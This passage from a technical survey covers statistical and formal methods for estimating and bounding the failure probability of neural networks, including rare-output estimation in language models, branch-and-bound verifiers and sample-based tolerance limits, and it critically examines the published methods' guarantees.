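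This works because the failing region lies entirely on the far side of a straight line through (0.9, 0.9). For more complicated regions, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses several such centres, called dominating points. A mixed-integer program finds the most likely failing input. The algorithm then cuts away the half-space beyond that point, searches what remains for the next one, and stops when no failing input is left. It samples from an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point found.

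Bai and colleagues prove that this scheme is asymptotically optimal for piecewise linear models with Gaussian inputs. As the event gets rarer, p shrinks exponentially, but the relative variance of the estimate grows at most polynomially. The theorem does not determine the error at a particular sample size. The search also carries the computational burden of exact verification. On a telescope dataset with ten inputs, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units already had 217 dominating points. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to guide the sampling instead. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and acknowledge that it depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet's.

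### A failing region that the chain never reaches

Both families can miss part of the failing set and return an estimate that is too low without any warning. A network with one input, uniform on [−1, 1], is enough to show this for splitting:

f(x) = 0.999998 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(2 − 10⁵·|x + 0.5|)

(The absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs.) The network fails in two places. The score rises gently towards x = 1, and inputs above 0.999998 fail, which contributes 10⁻⁶ to p. A very narrow spike at x = −0.5 contributes another 10⁻⁵. The true p is therefore 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

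Suppose splitting uses 1,000 points and moves of at most 0.1. The first level keeps the points above x = 0.8 and any that lie high on the spike. In about 99% of runs, no points lie on the spike, and no sequence of allowed moves leads there from 0.8. These runs consistently return about 10⁻⁶, which is 11 times too low. In the other 1%, one initial point lands on the spike, its copies replace the other points, and the estimate is around 0.0008, or 75 times too high. The average over all runs is about right, so an estimator can be nearly unbiased even if almost every run gives an estimate that is far too low.

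Importance sampling has the same weakness if q covers only one of two regions. Samples rarely land in the other region, and Bai and colleagues point out that a sample that does land there can carry an enormous weight. Their exhaustive search avoids this problem, but only when the mixed-integer program can be solved.

However, splitting's estimates matched plain sampling wherever Webb and colleagues could compare the two, and a spike as narrow as this one may be unusual in a trained network. An analyst can also check an estimate against plain samples. In the example, a million of them would contain about 11 failures, when the estimate predicts one. Running longer chains is a weaker check, because a chain with moves of 0.1 would never reach the spike.

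Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, suggest running the algorithm with different score functions and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. They study random processes that evolve over time, where the algorithm can simulate the rest of a path afresh instead of using a Markov chain to move copies. Their estimate is unbiased for any number of paths and any suitable score, so persistent disagreement between scores suggests that some runs are missing part of the rare event. Agreement is less informative, because runs with different scores can miss the same part.

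For neural networks, fixing the levels in advance, for example from a pilot run, also makes the estimate of the failure probability p unbiased, even if the chain mixes poorly. By Markov's inequality, the estimate then exceeds 100p in at most 1% of runs, so a hundredth of the estimate is a 99% confidence lower bound on p. Unbiasedness doesn't provide the upper bound that a safety certificate needs.

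### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) extended the problem to text in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their inputs are random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event is that the model's top prediction for the next token is a chosen target. They tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on 256 target tokens per model and distribution, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times. The reference values came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs, but they are less precise for the rarest targets, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many runs.

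Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use gradients to favour input tokens that make the target more likely, either one position at a time or with a Markov chain over whole inputs. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations just before the output instead of searching for inputs that trigger the target. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic activations that produce the target.

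Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. A simple Gaussian fit barely beat guessing a constant. But the importance samplers often returned zero, which the loss function cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates. They used a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. They also argue that searching for inputs that produce a given output must sometimes fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, the search would be infeasible, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

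Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reuse the benchmark with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They also apply splitting to the activations, with moves that follow the gradient of a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to those activations. When the loss treats over- and underestimates about equally, splitting beats QLD on the one- and four-layer models and ties on the two-layer model. QLD wins when the loss penalises underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's loss is of this second kind, penalising a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

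Splitting also produced some severe underestimates, especially on strings of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu trace these to the fitted distribution, whose tails don't match those of the real activations. More samples cannot fix this, because they only make the estimate of the fitted distribution's tail more precise.

### Forecasting from a small test

Harmful behaviour usually takes a whole response, so a single token is a poor stand-in for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell et al., 2026) fixes the query and estimates the probability that a randomly sampled response is harmful. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method alters the model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and reweights them to match the original model. This requires many fewer samples than querying the original.

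A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. Suppose that 10% of test queries have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and 1% have one above 10⁻⁴. The tail is roughly a straight line on the method's double-logarithmic scale, so each tenfold drop in the share of queries halves the exponent. The method therefore forecasts that 0.1% of queries have a probability above 10⁻² and 0.01% have one above 10⁻¹, even if no test query was that risky.

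Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predict how often queries exceed a threshold that none of the test queries reached. The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A log-normal fit underestimated the extreme values only moderately, but this error led it to severely underestimate how often risky queries occur.

Angell and colleagues use their per-query estimates in a similar way. If a share r of queries has a risk above some threshold, the chance that n independent queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is one in a million, the chance over a million queries is 63%. Both forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries. If users discover a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, the tail fitted to the test queries may be of little use for predicting the risk of the new ones.

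## Lower and upper bounds on the failure probability that hold with certainty

In the one-input network with a narrow spike, multi-level splitting usually missed the spike and returned an estimate 11 times too low. A deterministic verifier avoids this error because it bounds the score over whole regions instead of evaluating it at single points. It can't prove that an interval containing the spike is safe, so the probability of that interval stays in the upper bound on p.

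Guaranteed bounds on p all rest on this idea. The verifier divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to settle each one. A region is safe if the verifier proves that no input in it fails, and unsafe if it proves that every input in it fails. The remaining regions are undecided. Adding up the probabilities gives

P(unsafe regions) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(safe regions).

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided regions. The methods differ mainly in the shape of their regions, which affects how many they need and how hard each region's probability is to compute.

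### One linear bound for all inputs

PROVEN (Weng et al.) runs linear bound propagation once and bounds p from above by the probability that the resulting linear function aᵀx + b is negative. In the running example, the function 0.8 − 0.5(x1 + x2) gives p ≤ 0.02, four times the true value.

With many inputs, even the probability that a linear function is negative can be hard to compute. Gaussian noise is the easy case, because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. For uniform noise, the exact calculation is a continuous version of the knapsack counting problem. Weng and colleagues therefore use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any independent perturbations that are symmetric around zero and no larger than ε:

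P(aᵀX + b < 0) ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

The value of the linear function at the unperturbed input is m, which must be positive, and ‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a. In the running example, m = 0.8 and ‖a‖₂² = 0.5, so the inequality gives only p ≤ 0.53.

The inequality is much more useful in high dimensions, where independent perturbations largely cancel out. A worst-case proof needs m to be at least ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. The inequality gives p ≤ 0.0001 when m is at least 4.29 ε‖a‖₂. If a has 784 entries of equal size, as it might for an MNIST image, then ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, and the m needed for the probabilistic bound is 6.5 times smaller than for the worst-case proof.

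The gains in practice are smaller. In the published 2019 version of their paper, Weng and colleagues report certified radii about 1.8 and 3.5 times the worst-case radii, depending on the worst-case method. The linear function has to stay below the score over the whole ball, so it gets looser as the ball grows. For the running example at radius ε, it is 1.8 − ε − 0.5(x1 + x2). At the unperturbed input, the true score stays at 1.8 whatever the radius, but the linear function equals 1.8 − ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1.8. From that radius on, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound.

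The same effect appears in real networks. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the worst-case certified radius is 0.0316. Allowing a failure probability of up to 0.0001 raises the radius to 0.0556, but allowing up to 0.95 raises it only to 0.0582. A tighter linear bound would therefore help far more than a more permissive threshold. Each certificate also covers only one competing class, so by the union bound, certifying a digit against all nine others at 0.0001 each guarantees a total failure probability of at most 0.0009.

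In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) choose a single ellipsoid that contains the random input with a known probability and try to prove that the network is safe on all of it. If the proof succeeds, p is at most the probability that the input falls outside the ellipsoid. To make the proof tractable, they describe each ReLU by linear and quadratic constraints and solve a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices.

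In the running example with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/3, the largest safe circle has radius 1.27. About 0.07% of the noise falls outside this circle, so p ≤ 0.0007, which is ten times the true value. With Chebyshev's inequality, the method needs only the mean and covariance of the noise, but the bound weakens to 0.14. The method's main drawback is its computational demands. It ran out of memory on every problem when Wang and Tsiotras tried it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

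### Splitting the input space

A single linear bound or ellipsoid leaves a gap that more computing time cannot close. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, close it gradually by cutting the input space into boxes. Their algorithm, PV, keeps a list of undecided boxes and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of the boxes with the largest probabilities.
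2. Bound the score on each box by linear bound propagation.
3. Subtract the probability of every safe box from the upper bound on p, and add the probability of every unsafe box to the lower bound.
4. Cut each box that is still undecided in two along one input, and return both halves to the list.

The algorithm stops as soon as the bounds answer the question, for example because the upper bound has dropped below θ.

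The running example is simplest with two cuts at a time, which split each undecided square into four. The table shows the resulting bounds.

| Side of the smallest squares | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/64 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 3/256 (0.0117) |
| 1/16 | 3/1024 (0.0029) | 10/1024 (0.0098) |

In the first three rounds, only the square at the corner (1, 1) stays undecided. By the fifth round, three small squares lie entirely beyond the line x1 + x2 = 1.8 and are unsafe, while seven still straddle it. By then the verifier has checked 29 squares, and its upper bound is half of PROVEN's. After that, each round roughly doubles the number of undecided squares and halves the gap between the bounds.

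The probability of a box is easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of one-dimensional probabilities. PV also accepts mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through a chain of conditional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian noise, the user adds a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent noise into correlated noise. PV cuts an unbounded input at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded outer box has a negligible probability.

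Some properties combine several probabilities. To check whether the approval rate for disadvantaged applicants is at least 0.8 times the rate for advantaged ones, PV bounds the probabilities involved and then the ratio. If the first rate lies between 0.40 and 0.44 and the second between 0.48 and 0.50, the ratio is at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which proves the property even though neither rate is known exactly.

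Boetius and colleagues prove that PV's bounds are valid at every step, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a correct interval. They also prove that the bounds converge to p if a score of exactly zero has probability zero and the algorithm keeps cutting along every input. Their fastest rule for choosing cuts picks the one it estimates would tighten the bounds most. This rule doesn't satisfy the second condition, but a variant that periodically cuts the longest side does, and is about as fast.

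PV is much faster than earlier tools with the same kind of guarantee. On a set of fairness problems with two or three inputs, it took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the older verifier FairSquare, on the problems that both solved. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it averaged 21 seconds, while the reported time for SpaceScanner was 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from census data, with one to eight inputs, and PV solved seven of its eight problems within an hour.

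Eight inputs is still very few. The undecided boxes cover the boundary between passing and failing inputs, which has n − 1 dimensions for a network with n inputs. When the boundary depends on every input, halving the gap between the bounds takes about 2^(n−1) times as many boxes. This factor is 2 in the running example, 16 for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and more than 10²³⁵ for an MNIST image.

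### Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input

BaB-prob, the algorithm of Wang and Tsiotras, splits on the signs of preactivations instead. The running example has one ReLU, so one split is enough. If x1 + x2 is negative, the score is 1.8 and no input fails. If the sum is nonnegative, the score is 1.8 − (x1 + x2), and the inputs that fail are those with a sum above 1.8. They make up 0.005 of the square, so the lower and upper bounds are both 0.005. PV would need infinitely many boxes to get this result, because no finite set of boxes fits a diagonal line exactly.

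The number of splits needed also doesn't depend on how rare the failures are. If the constant 1.8 in the network were 1.99998, p would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and one split would still give the exact value. Even PROVEN's single linear bound would give p ≤ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A sampling test would need 23 billion failure-free runs to establish the same bound at 99% confidence.

In deeper networks, the condition that a neuron's preactivation is nonnegative is usually not linear in the input. BaB-prob replaces it with two linear conditions from bound propagation: a stricter one that guarantees the sign and contributes to the lower bound on the case's probability, and a looser one that includes every input with that sign and contributes to the upper bound. At each step, the algorithm splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. Once a case has no unstable neurons, the conditions are exact and the gap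 is zero.

The choice of which neuron to split matters because a split can introduce error. Wang and Tsiotras measure this by a neuron's uncertainty level, the probability that its linear bounds do not determine its sign. They test two rules for choosing the neuron. The ordered rule always picks an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one, where the uncertainty level is zero. The scored rule picks the neuron that a heuristic from deterministic verification rates as most helpful, but skips any whose uncertainty level exceeds 0.01. The ordered rule generally needs fewer splits on fully connected networks, but the scored rule needs up to 100 times fewer on convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer.

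ProbStar, an earlier method, also divides the inputs by the signs of preactivations, but it works forward through the network. It represents the noisy input as a set with a Gaussian distribution and passes this set through each layer, splitting it in two wherever a ReLU's sign is uncertain. The network is linear on each of the final sets, so ProbStar can compute which part of each set violates the property. Its exact mode follows every set to the end, while its approximate mode saves time but leaves a gap between the bounds. Li and colleagues note that ProbStar works only for ReLU networks because it enumerates linear pieces.

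### Few inputs or few uncertain neurons

Wang and Tsiotras compared PROVEN, PV and both versions of BaB-prob on problems with θ = 0.05 and a limit of 120 seconds each. The table gives the share of problems that each method solved.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
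| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers of 64 channels | 784 | 37% | 0% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| VNN-COMP: CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |
| VNN-COMP: sentence classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| VNN-COMP: ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
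| VNN-COMP: LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| VNN-COMP: Cersyve control tasks | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

BaB-prob clearly outperforms PV on images and sentences, but PV does better on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, where there are few inputs to split. The number of inputs doesn't fully explain these results, because BaB-prob also solved every Cersyve problem, and those have at most five inputs. The number of neurons whose sign is uncertain probably matters just as much.

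On CIFAR-100, splitting added little. PROVEN solved 49% of the problems in an average of 0.17 seconds, while the better version of BaB-prob solved 57% but took almost a minute on average. It therefore makes sense to try a single linear bound first, as BaB-prob does before its first split.

The image problems are easier than they may seem. For MNIST, Wang and Tsiotras chose Gaussian noise that stays within a ball of radius 0.02 with probability 99.7%. If this is an L2 ball and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise typically changes each pixel by about a sixth of a step on the 255-step scale. Each problem also involves only one competing class, picked at random. Many of these networks may have no failures inside the ball, in which case an ordinary deterministic proof would be enough. The comparison doesn't include a deterministic verifier, so it doesn't show how often a probabilistic method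 was necessary.

It also restricts PV, which can process large numbers of boxes in parallel, to batches of four or eight. Larger batches might have helped on the smaller problems, but they could hardly offset the exponential number of boxes that images require.

### Using samples to place the cuts

Samples can speed up a guaranteed method without weakening its guarantee, as long as they only influence where to cut. Li and colleagues (not the group behind ProCerDCL) use samples this way. Their regions, called probabilistic hulls, are boxes aligned with the axes of the Gaussian noise, so their probabilities are easy to compute.

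The algorithm draws random inputs from the undecided box with the highest probability. If some fail and others pass, it draws more and tends to keep those with scores close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts the box along one input at a time so that the network's outputs vary as little as possible within each part. A deterministic verifier checks every part, so an unlucky sample may lead to a poor cut and slow progress, but not to a false bound.

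Cuts that follow the boundary closely can produce long, thin boxes, on which linear bounds are loose. The splitting rule therefore gives preference to cuts along inputs where the samples are widely spread. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the average gap was 0.25 with this rule, compared with 0.92 when cutting along the longest side. On ACAS Xu, the rule reduced the gap from 0.065 to 0.034.

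Li and colleagues ran the full method on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. The intervals for 1 − p were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. ProbStar's intervals were wider on every network, at 0.046 to 0.120, and took 145 to 747 seconds, although ProbStar could use only the CPU, not the GPU. Basic branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. This baseline is weaker than PV as Boetius and colleagues run it, because PV normally uses a more sophisticated rule for choosing cuts.

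A wider interval can still have the tighter bound at one end. For one network, Li and colleagues bound the failure probability p between 0 and 1.53%, and ProbStar bounds it between 0.28% and 6.63%. If both tools are correct, p is in the overlap, between 0.28% and 1.53%. The overlap of two guaranteed intervals also holds with certainty, whereas the overlap of two 99% confidence intervals is only guaranteed to have at least 98% confidence.

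The method also works for networks without ReLUs. On versions of the nine networks that use the smooth tanh function, its intervals were at most 0.078 wide, compared with up to 0.232 for basic branch and bound after 30 minutes.

### Bounds for a range of input distributions

All these bounds assume that the input distribution is known exactly. A probability box, or p-box, relaxes this assumption by using a lower and an upper curve to bound the probability that a variable is at most t, for every t. The box includes every distribution between the two curves, and a verifier must then find bounds on p that hold for all of them.

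In the running example, an input can fail only if x1 and x2 are both above 0.8, because neither can exceed 1. Suppose an analyst knows only that each exceeds 0.8 with probability at most 0.1. If they are independent, then p ≤ 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they may depend on each other, the bound is only p ≤ 0.1, because both could exceed 0.8 whenever either one does.

Earlier work had computed guaranteed bounds from p-boxes for ReLU networks by enclosing sets of possible values layer by layer. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) point out that these enclosures make the bounds too loose. They instead cover the input p-box with sample points, run the network on them, and prove bounds on the error of the result when the covering is dense enough. On ACAS Xu, they use the method both as a verifier and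 to check how loose the older bounds are.

### How certain the published bounds are

The BaB-prob program estimates the probability of each case from 100,000 random samples. Computing these probabilities exactly is hard because each case covers a polytope, a region with flat faces, rather than a box. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard. For Gaussian noise, there is no simple formula when several linear conditions must hold at once.

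Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence of more than 1 − 10⁻⁴ for nearly all their verdicts, but this figure is approximate. The calculation uses estimated probabilities where the formula requires the true ones. The program also checks the confidence repeatedly and stops once it is high enough, without correcting for the repeated checks. If time runs out first, the verdict still counts as a success.

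With these estimates, a "yes" from BaB-prob is no stronger than one from a plain sampling test. To show that p is at most 0.05 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁴, an analyst needs 180 random runs of the network without a failure. BaB-prob draws more than 500 times as many samples for a single case. The estimates also remove its advantage for rare failures. In the modified example with p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹, 100,000 samples would almost certainly contain no failures, so the estimated probability would be zero. Calculating the probabilities exactly or with guarantees would restore both advantages but take longer.

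Gaussian noise causes a different problem, because it can fall anywhere and linear bounds hold only inside a bounded region. Wang and Tsiotras cut the distribution off at a ball that contains 99.7% of it. A bound of p ≤ 0.05 for the truncated distribution then becomes p ≤ 0.053 for the full one, since all the noise outside the ball could cause failures. The difference hardly matters at θ = 0.05, but the same cut-off could never support a claim that p is below 0.003.

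Weng and colleagues also aim to keep 99.7% of the noise inside the ball, by limiting its standard deviation to a third of the radius. But their analysis uses an L∞ ball, where the 99.7% applies to each coordinate separately. With 784 independent coordinates and a standard deviation of exactly a third of the radius, the noise stays inside the ball only 12% of the time. The linear bound may not hold for the other 88%, so a Gaussian certificate at that setting doesn't bound p for the full distribution.

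Li and colleagues also start from a bounded region, which contains more than 99.999% of the noise. However, their lower bound on 1 − p counts only boxes that the verifier proved safe, and their upper bound subtracts only boxes that it proved unsafe. The noise outside the region is therefore included in the gap between the bounds, so the interval is valid for the full distribution.

Their intervals have a weaker guarantee on width in practice than in theory. As written, the algorithm stops when the total probability of all undecided boxes falls below a chosen number, which limits the width of the interval to that number. In the experiments, it stops when the largest undecided box is small enough. For ACAS Xu, the limit on box size was 10⁻⁵, yet the intervals were between 0.015 and 0.076 wide, so more than a thousand boxes were still undecided on every network. The bounds are valid under either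 rule, but only the written rule lets the user choose the maximum width in advance.

Rounding errors affect even PV, which computes box probabilities without sampling. Boetius and colleagues describe its bounds as absolutely certain but leave floating-point errors for future work. Errors in the probabilities are negligible for an interval such as 0.003 to 0.01, but they matter when p is very small. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a calculation that subtracts safe probabilities from 1 cannot resolve smaller differences. Errors in the score could be more serious because they could make a box with a few failing inputs look safe. A fully guaranteed implementation would have to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

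### Where guaranteed bounds become too wide

Computing tight bounds on p is #P-hard in general, so some exponential growth is unavoidable unless the complexity classes collapse. PV's running time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and BaB-prob's with the number of unstable neurons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method also scales poorly with dimension in the worst case, and that a box that barely touches the boundary can take many cuts to resolve.

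This can happen early, as it did with the rocket-landing controller, which has nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The property requires the controller to respond to a tilt by steering the right way. On the hardest of four problems, the interval for 1 − p was still 0.65 wide when the algorithm stopped, compared with 0.72 for ProbStar. On the other three, Li and colleagues obtained widths of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.08.

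An interval 0.65 wide provides very little information about the controller. By Hoeffding's inequality, 26 random runs would give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence. Using smaller boxes would narrow the guaranteed interval, but with nine inputs, each halving of its width could require 256 times as many boxes.

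## Worst-case claims and output ranges estimated from samples

Guaranteed bounds get looser as networks grow, so several methods estimate the range of a network's outputs from random samples. If the lowest possible score is positive, no perturbation makes the network fail, but a range estimated from samples can't establish this worst-case claim. It supports a weaker conclusion, which the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s.

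### Wilks's tolerance limit

Suppose we draw n independent inputs and record the largest output, and let v be the value that 99% of all outputs stay below. The largest sampled output is below v only if every sampled output is, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. For n = 459 this is 0.0099, so with 99% confidence the largest of 459 sampled outputs exceeds at least 99% of the output distribution. More generally, the largest of n sampled outputs exceeds at least a share R of the distribution with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, whatever the distribution's shape.

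Up to 1% of outputs may still lie above the limit, by any amount. Similar reasoning applies to the lowest score. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of inputs score below the lowest of 459 samples. If that lowest score is not negative, then p ≤ 0.01 with the same confidence, which matches the result of a threshold test with θ = 0.01 and no failures.

In the running example, 459 uniform samples contain no failure with probability 0.995⁴⁵⁹, about one run in ten. In such a run, the sampled scores all lie between 0 and 1.8. Anyone who took this for the full range would declare the network safe, although the score at (1, 1) is −0.2. The tolerance statement is still true, since only 0.5% of the square fails.

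### Listing safe regions

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, apply the tolerance limit box by box. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, lists where the safe inputs are instead of only measuring their share, so that a developer could, for example, retrain the network on the rest. It works much like the branch-and-bound verifier PV, with samples in place of proofs:

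1. Draw n random inputs from a box and compute their scores.
2. If no score is negative, list the box as safe. If all are negative, list it as unsafe.
3. Otherwise cut the box in half and repeat, until the sides reach a minimum length ε (not the perturbation radius).

With n = 3,500, ε-ProVe guarantees with 99.9% confidence that, for all "safe" boxes at once, at most 0.5% of each box fails. The whole square of the running example would meet this bound, since exactly 0.5% of it fails, but ε-ProVe would almost certainly split it because 3,500 samples contain about 17 failures on average.

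The theorem behind this guarantee also gives a lower bound on how much of the safe volume the list covers. If the safe set splits into boxes with sides of at least kε, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10 this is 64% with two inputs but only 33% with five. The proof also requires ε^d to exceed the 0.5%, which leaves room for fewer than 200 boxes. Four of the six main published runs listed more than that, so their coverage is an empirical result, though a good one. On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe listed 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the domain in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and showed that 79.1% was safe. On one ACAS Xu network, it covered 97.5% in 27 seconds, where about 99.25% was safe.

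That last figure came from a million plain samples, which took 0.6 seconds, so ε-ProVe is worth running only when it matters where the safe inputs are. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that ε-ProVe's boxes are often highly fragmented and can exhaust memory, and proposes a successor, RF-ProVe, inspired by random forests.

### Sampled ranges inside linear bounds

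Linear bound propagation needs a range [l, u] for every neuron's preactivation, but the ranges it computes become too wide in deep layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces them with ranges estimated from random inputs. Its method, PT-LiRPA, draws the upper line of each ReLU between the sampled l and u, and the narrower range usually gives a tighter line. PT-LiRPA then minimises the final linear bound over the whole perturbation set, not just the samples.

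This last step makes a wrong certificate unlikely in the running example. Suppose the sampled sums x1 + x2 range from −1.9 to 1.7, so no sample fails. The line through (−1.9, 0) and (1.7, 1.7) reaches 1.84 at a sum of 2, so the bound on the score at (1, 1) is −0.04 and PT-LiRPA issues no certificate. It can issue a wrong certificate only if the largest sampled sum is below about 1.63, which happens in about one run in 3,000 with 459 samples.

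A small change to the network removes the protection. Take

h(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8),

which scores −0.1 at (1, 1). If no sampled sum exceeds 1.8, the neuron looks permanently inactive, PT-LiRPA replaces it with zero, and the bound is 0.1 everywhere. Counting also the runs in which the neuron is only slightly active, 459 samples lead to a wrong certificate more than half the time. (PT-LiRPA runs a gradient attack first, which might find the failure.)

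Marzari and colleagues therefore add a correction from extreme value theory. If Y1 and Y2 are the largest and second-largest samples, the corrected maximum is

Y1 + (Y1 − Y2) / ((1 − δ′)^(−1/a) − 1),

where δ′ is the allowed error probability for one end of one range, and a describes how quickly the distribution thins out near its maximum. de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, gives the mirror-image formula for a minimum and proves that the error approaches δ′ as the number of samples grows. Marzari and colleagues print the exponent as −a instead of −1/a. With their estimator of a, the printed version misses the true maximum with probability of about a²δ′, which is much larger than δ′ when a is large.

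In the running example a = 2, because the share of the square with a sum above 2 − t is t²/8. With δ′ = 0.01, applying de Carvalho's formula directly to the sampled scores cuts the wrong "safe" verdicts from one run in ten to about one in 1,700, while the printed formula cuts them to about one in 430. But the correction makes the range very wide, because the two lowest of 459 scores differ by about 0.06 on average and the formula multiplies this gap by 198. If the constant in the network were 3 instead of 1.8, the score would never fall below 1, yet the corrected range would include negative scores in more than nine runs out of ten.

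### What a PT-LiRPA certificate covers

PT-LiRPA has two guarantees, one with the correction and one without. Without it, the linear bound holds for at least a share R of the inputs, with a chosen confidence. A positive bound then shows only that p ≤ 1 − R. Testing the output directly and finding no failures establishes the same limit with far fewer samples, because PT-LiRPA has to divide its error allowance among all the neurons. For a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the 350,000 samples per neuron used in the experiments give R of about 93% at 99% confidence. This figure is slightly too high, because the proof applies Wilks's one-sided formula to ranges with two sampled ends. For an interval that contains 99% of the distribution with 99% confidence, the one-sided formula gives 459 samples, but 662 are needed.

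The corrected claim is that the linear bound holds for *every* input in the perturbation set, with confidence of at least 1 − 2mδ′ for m neurons. This worst-case claim holds only in the limit of many samples and under an assumption about the tail. In high dimensions, approaching that limit may take a very large number of samples. For example, a neuron that adds 784 pixel changes with equal weights can reach 784ε, but the largest of 350,000 uniform samples is typically about 75ε. Samples this far from the maximum contain little information about the tail near it.

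The stated confidence is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. For 2,048 neurons, 99% confidence requires a δ′ of about 0.0000024. Marzari and colleagues measured the correction on a network of that size at δ′ = 0.01, where it averaged 8.8% of the smallest observed value. At the required δ′, the correction would be at least 4,000 times as large, and ranges that wide could hardly tighten the bounds. Branch and bound adds to the problem because PT-LiRPA estimates new ranges for every subproblem but doesn't divide the error among them.

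The reported gains are large. The table gives the average certified L∞ radius over ten images, with CROWN, an early linear bound method, as the worst-case baseline.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
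| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

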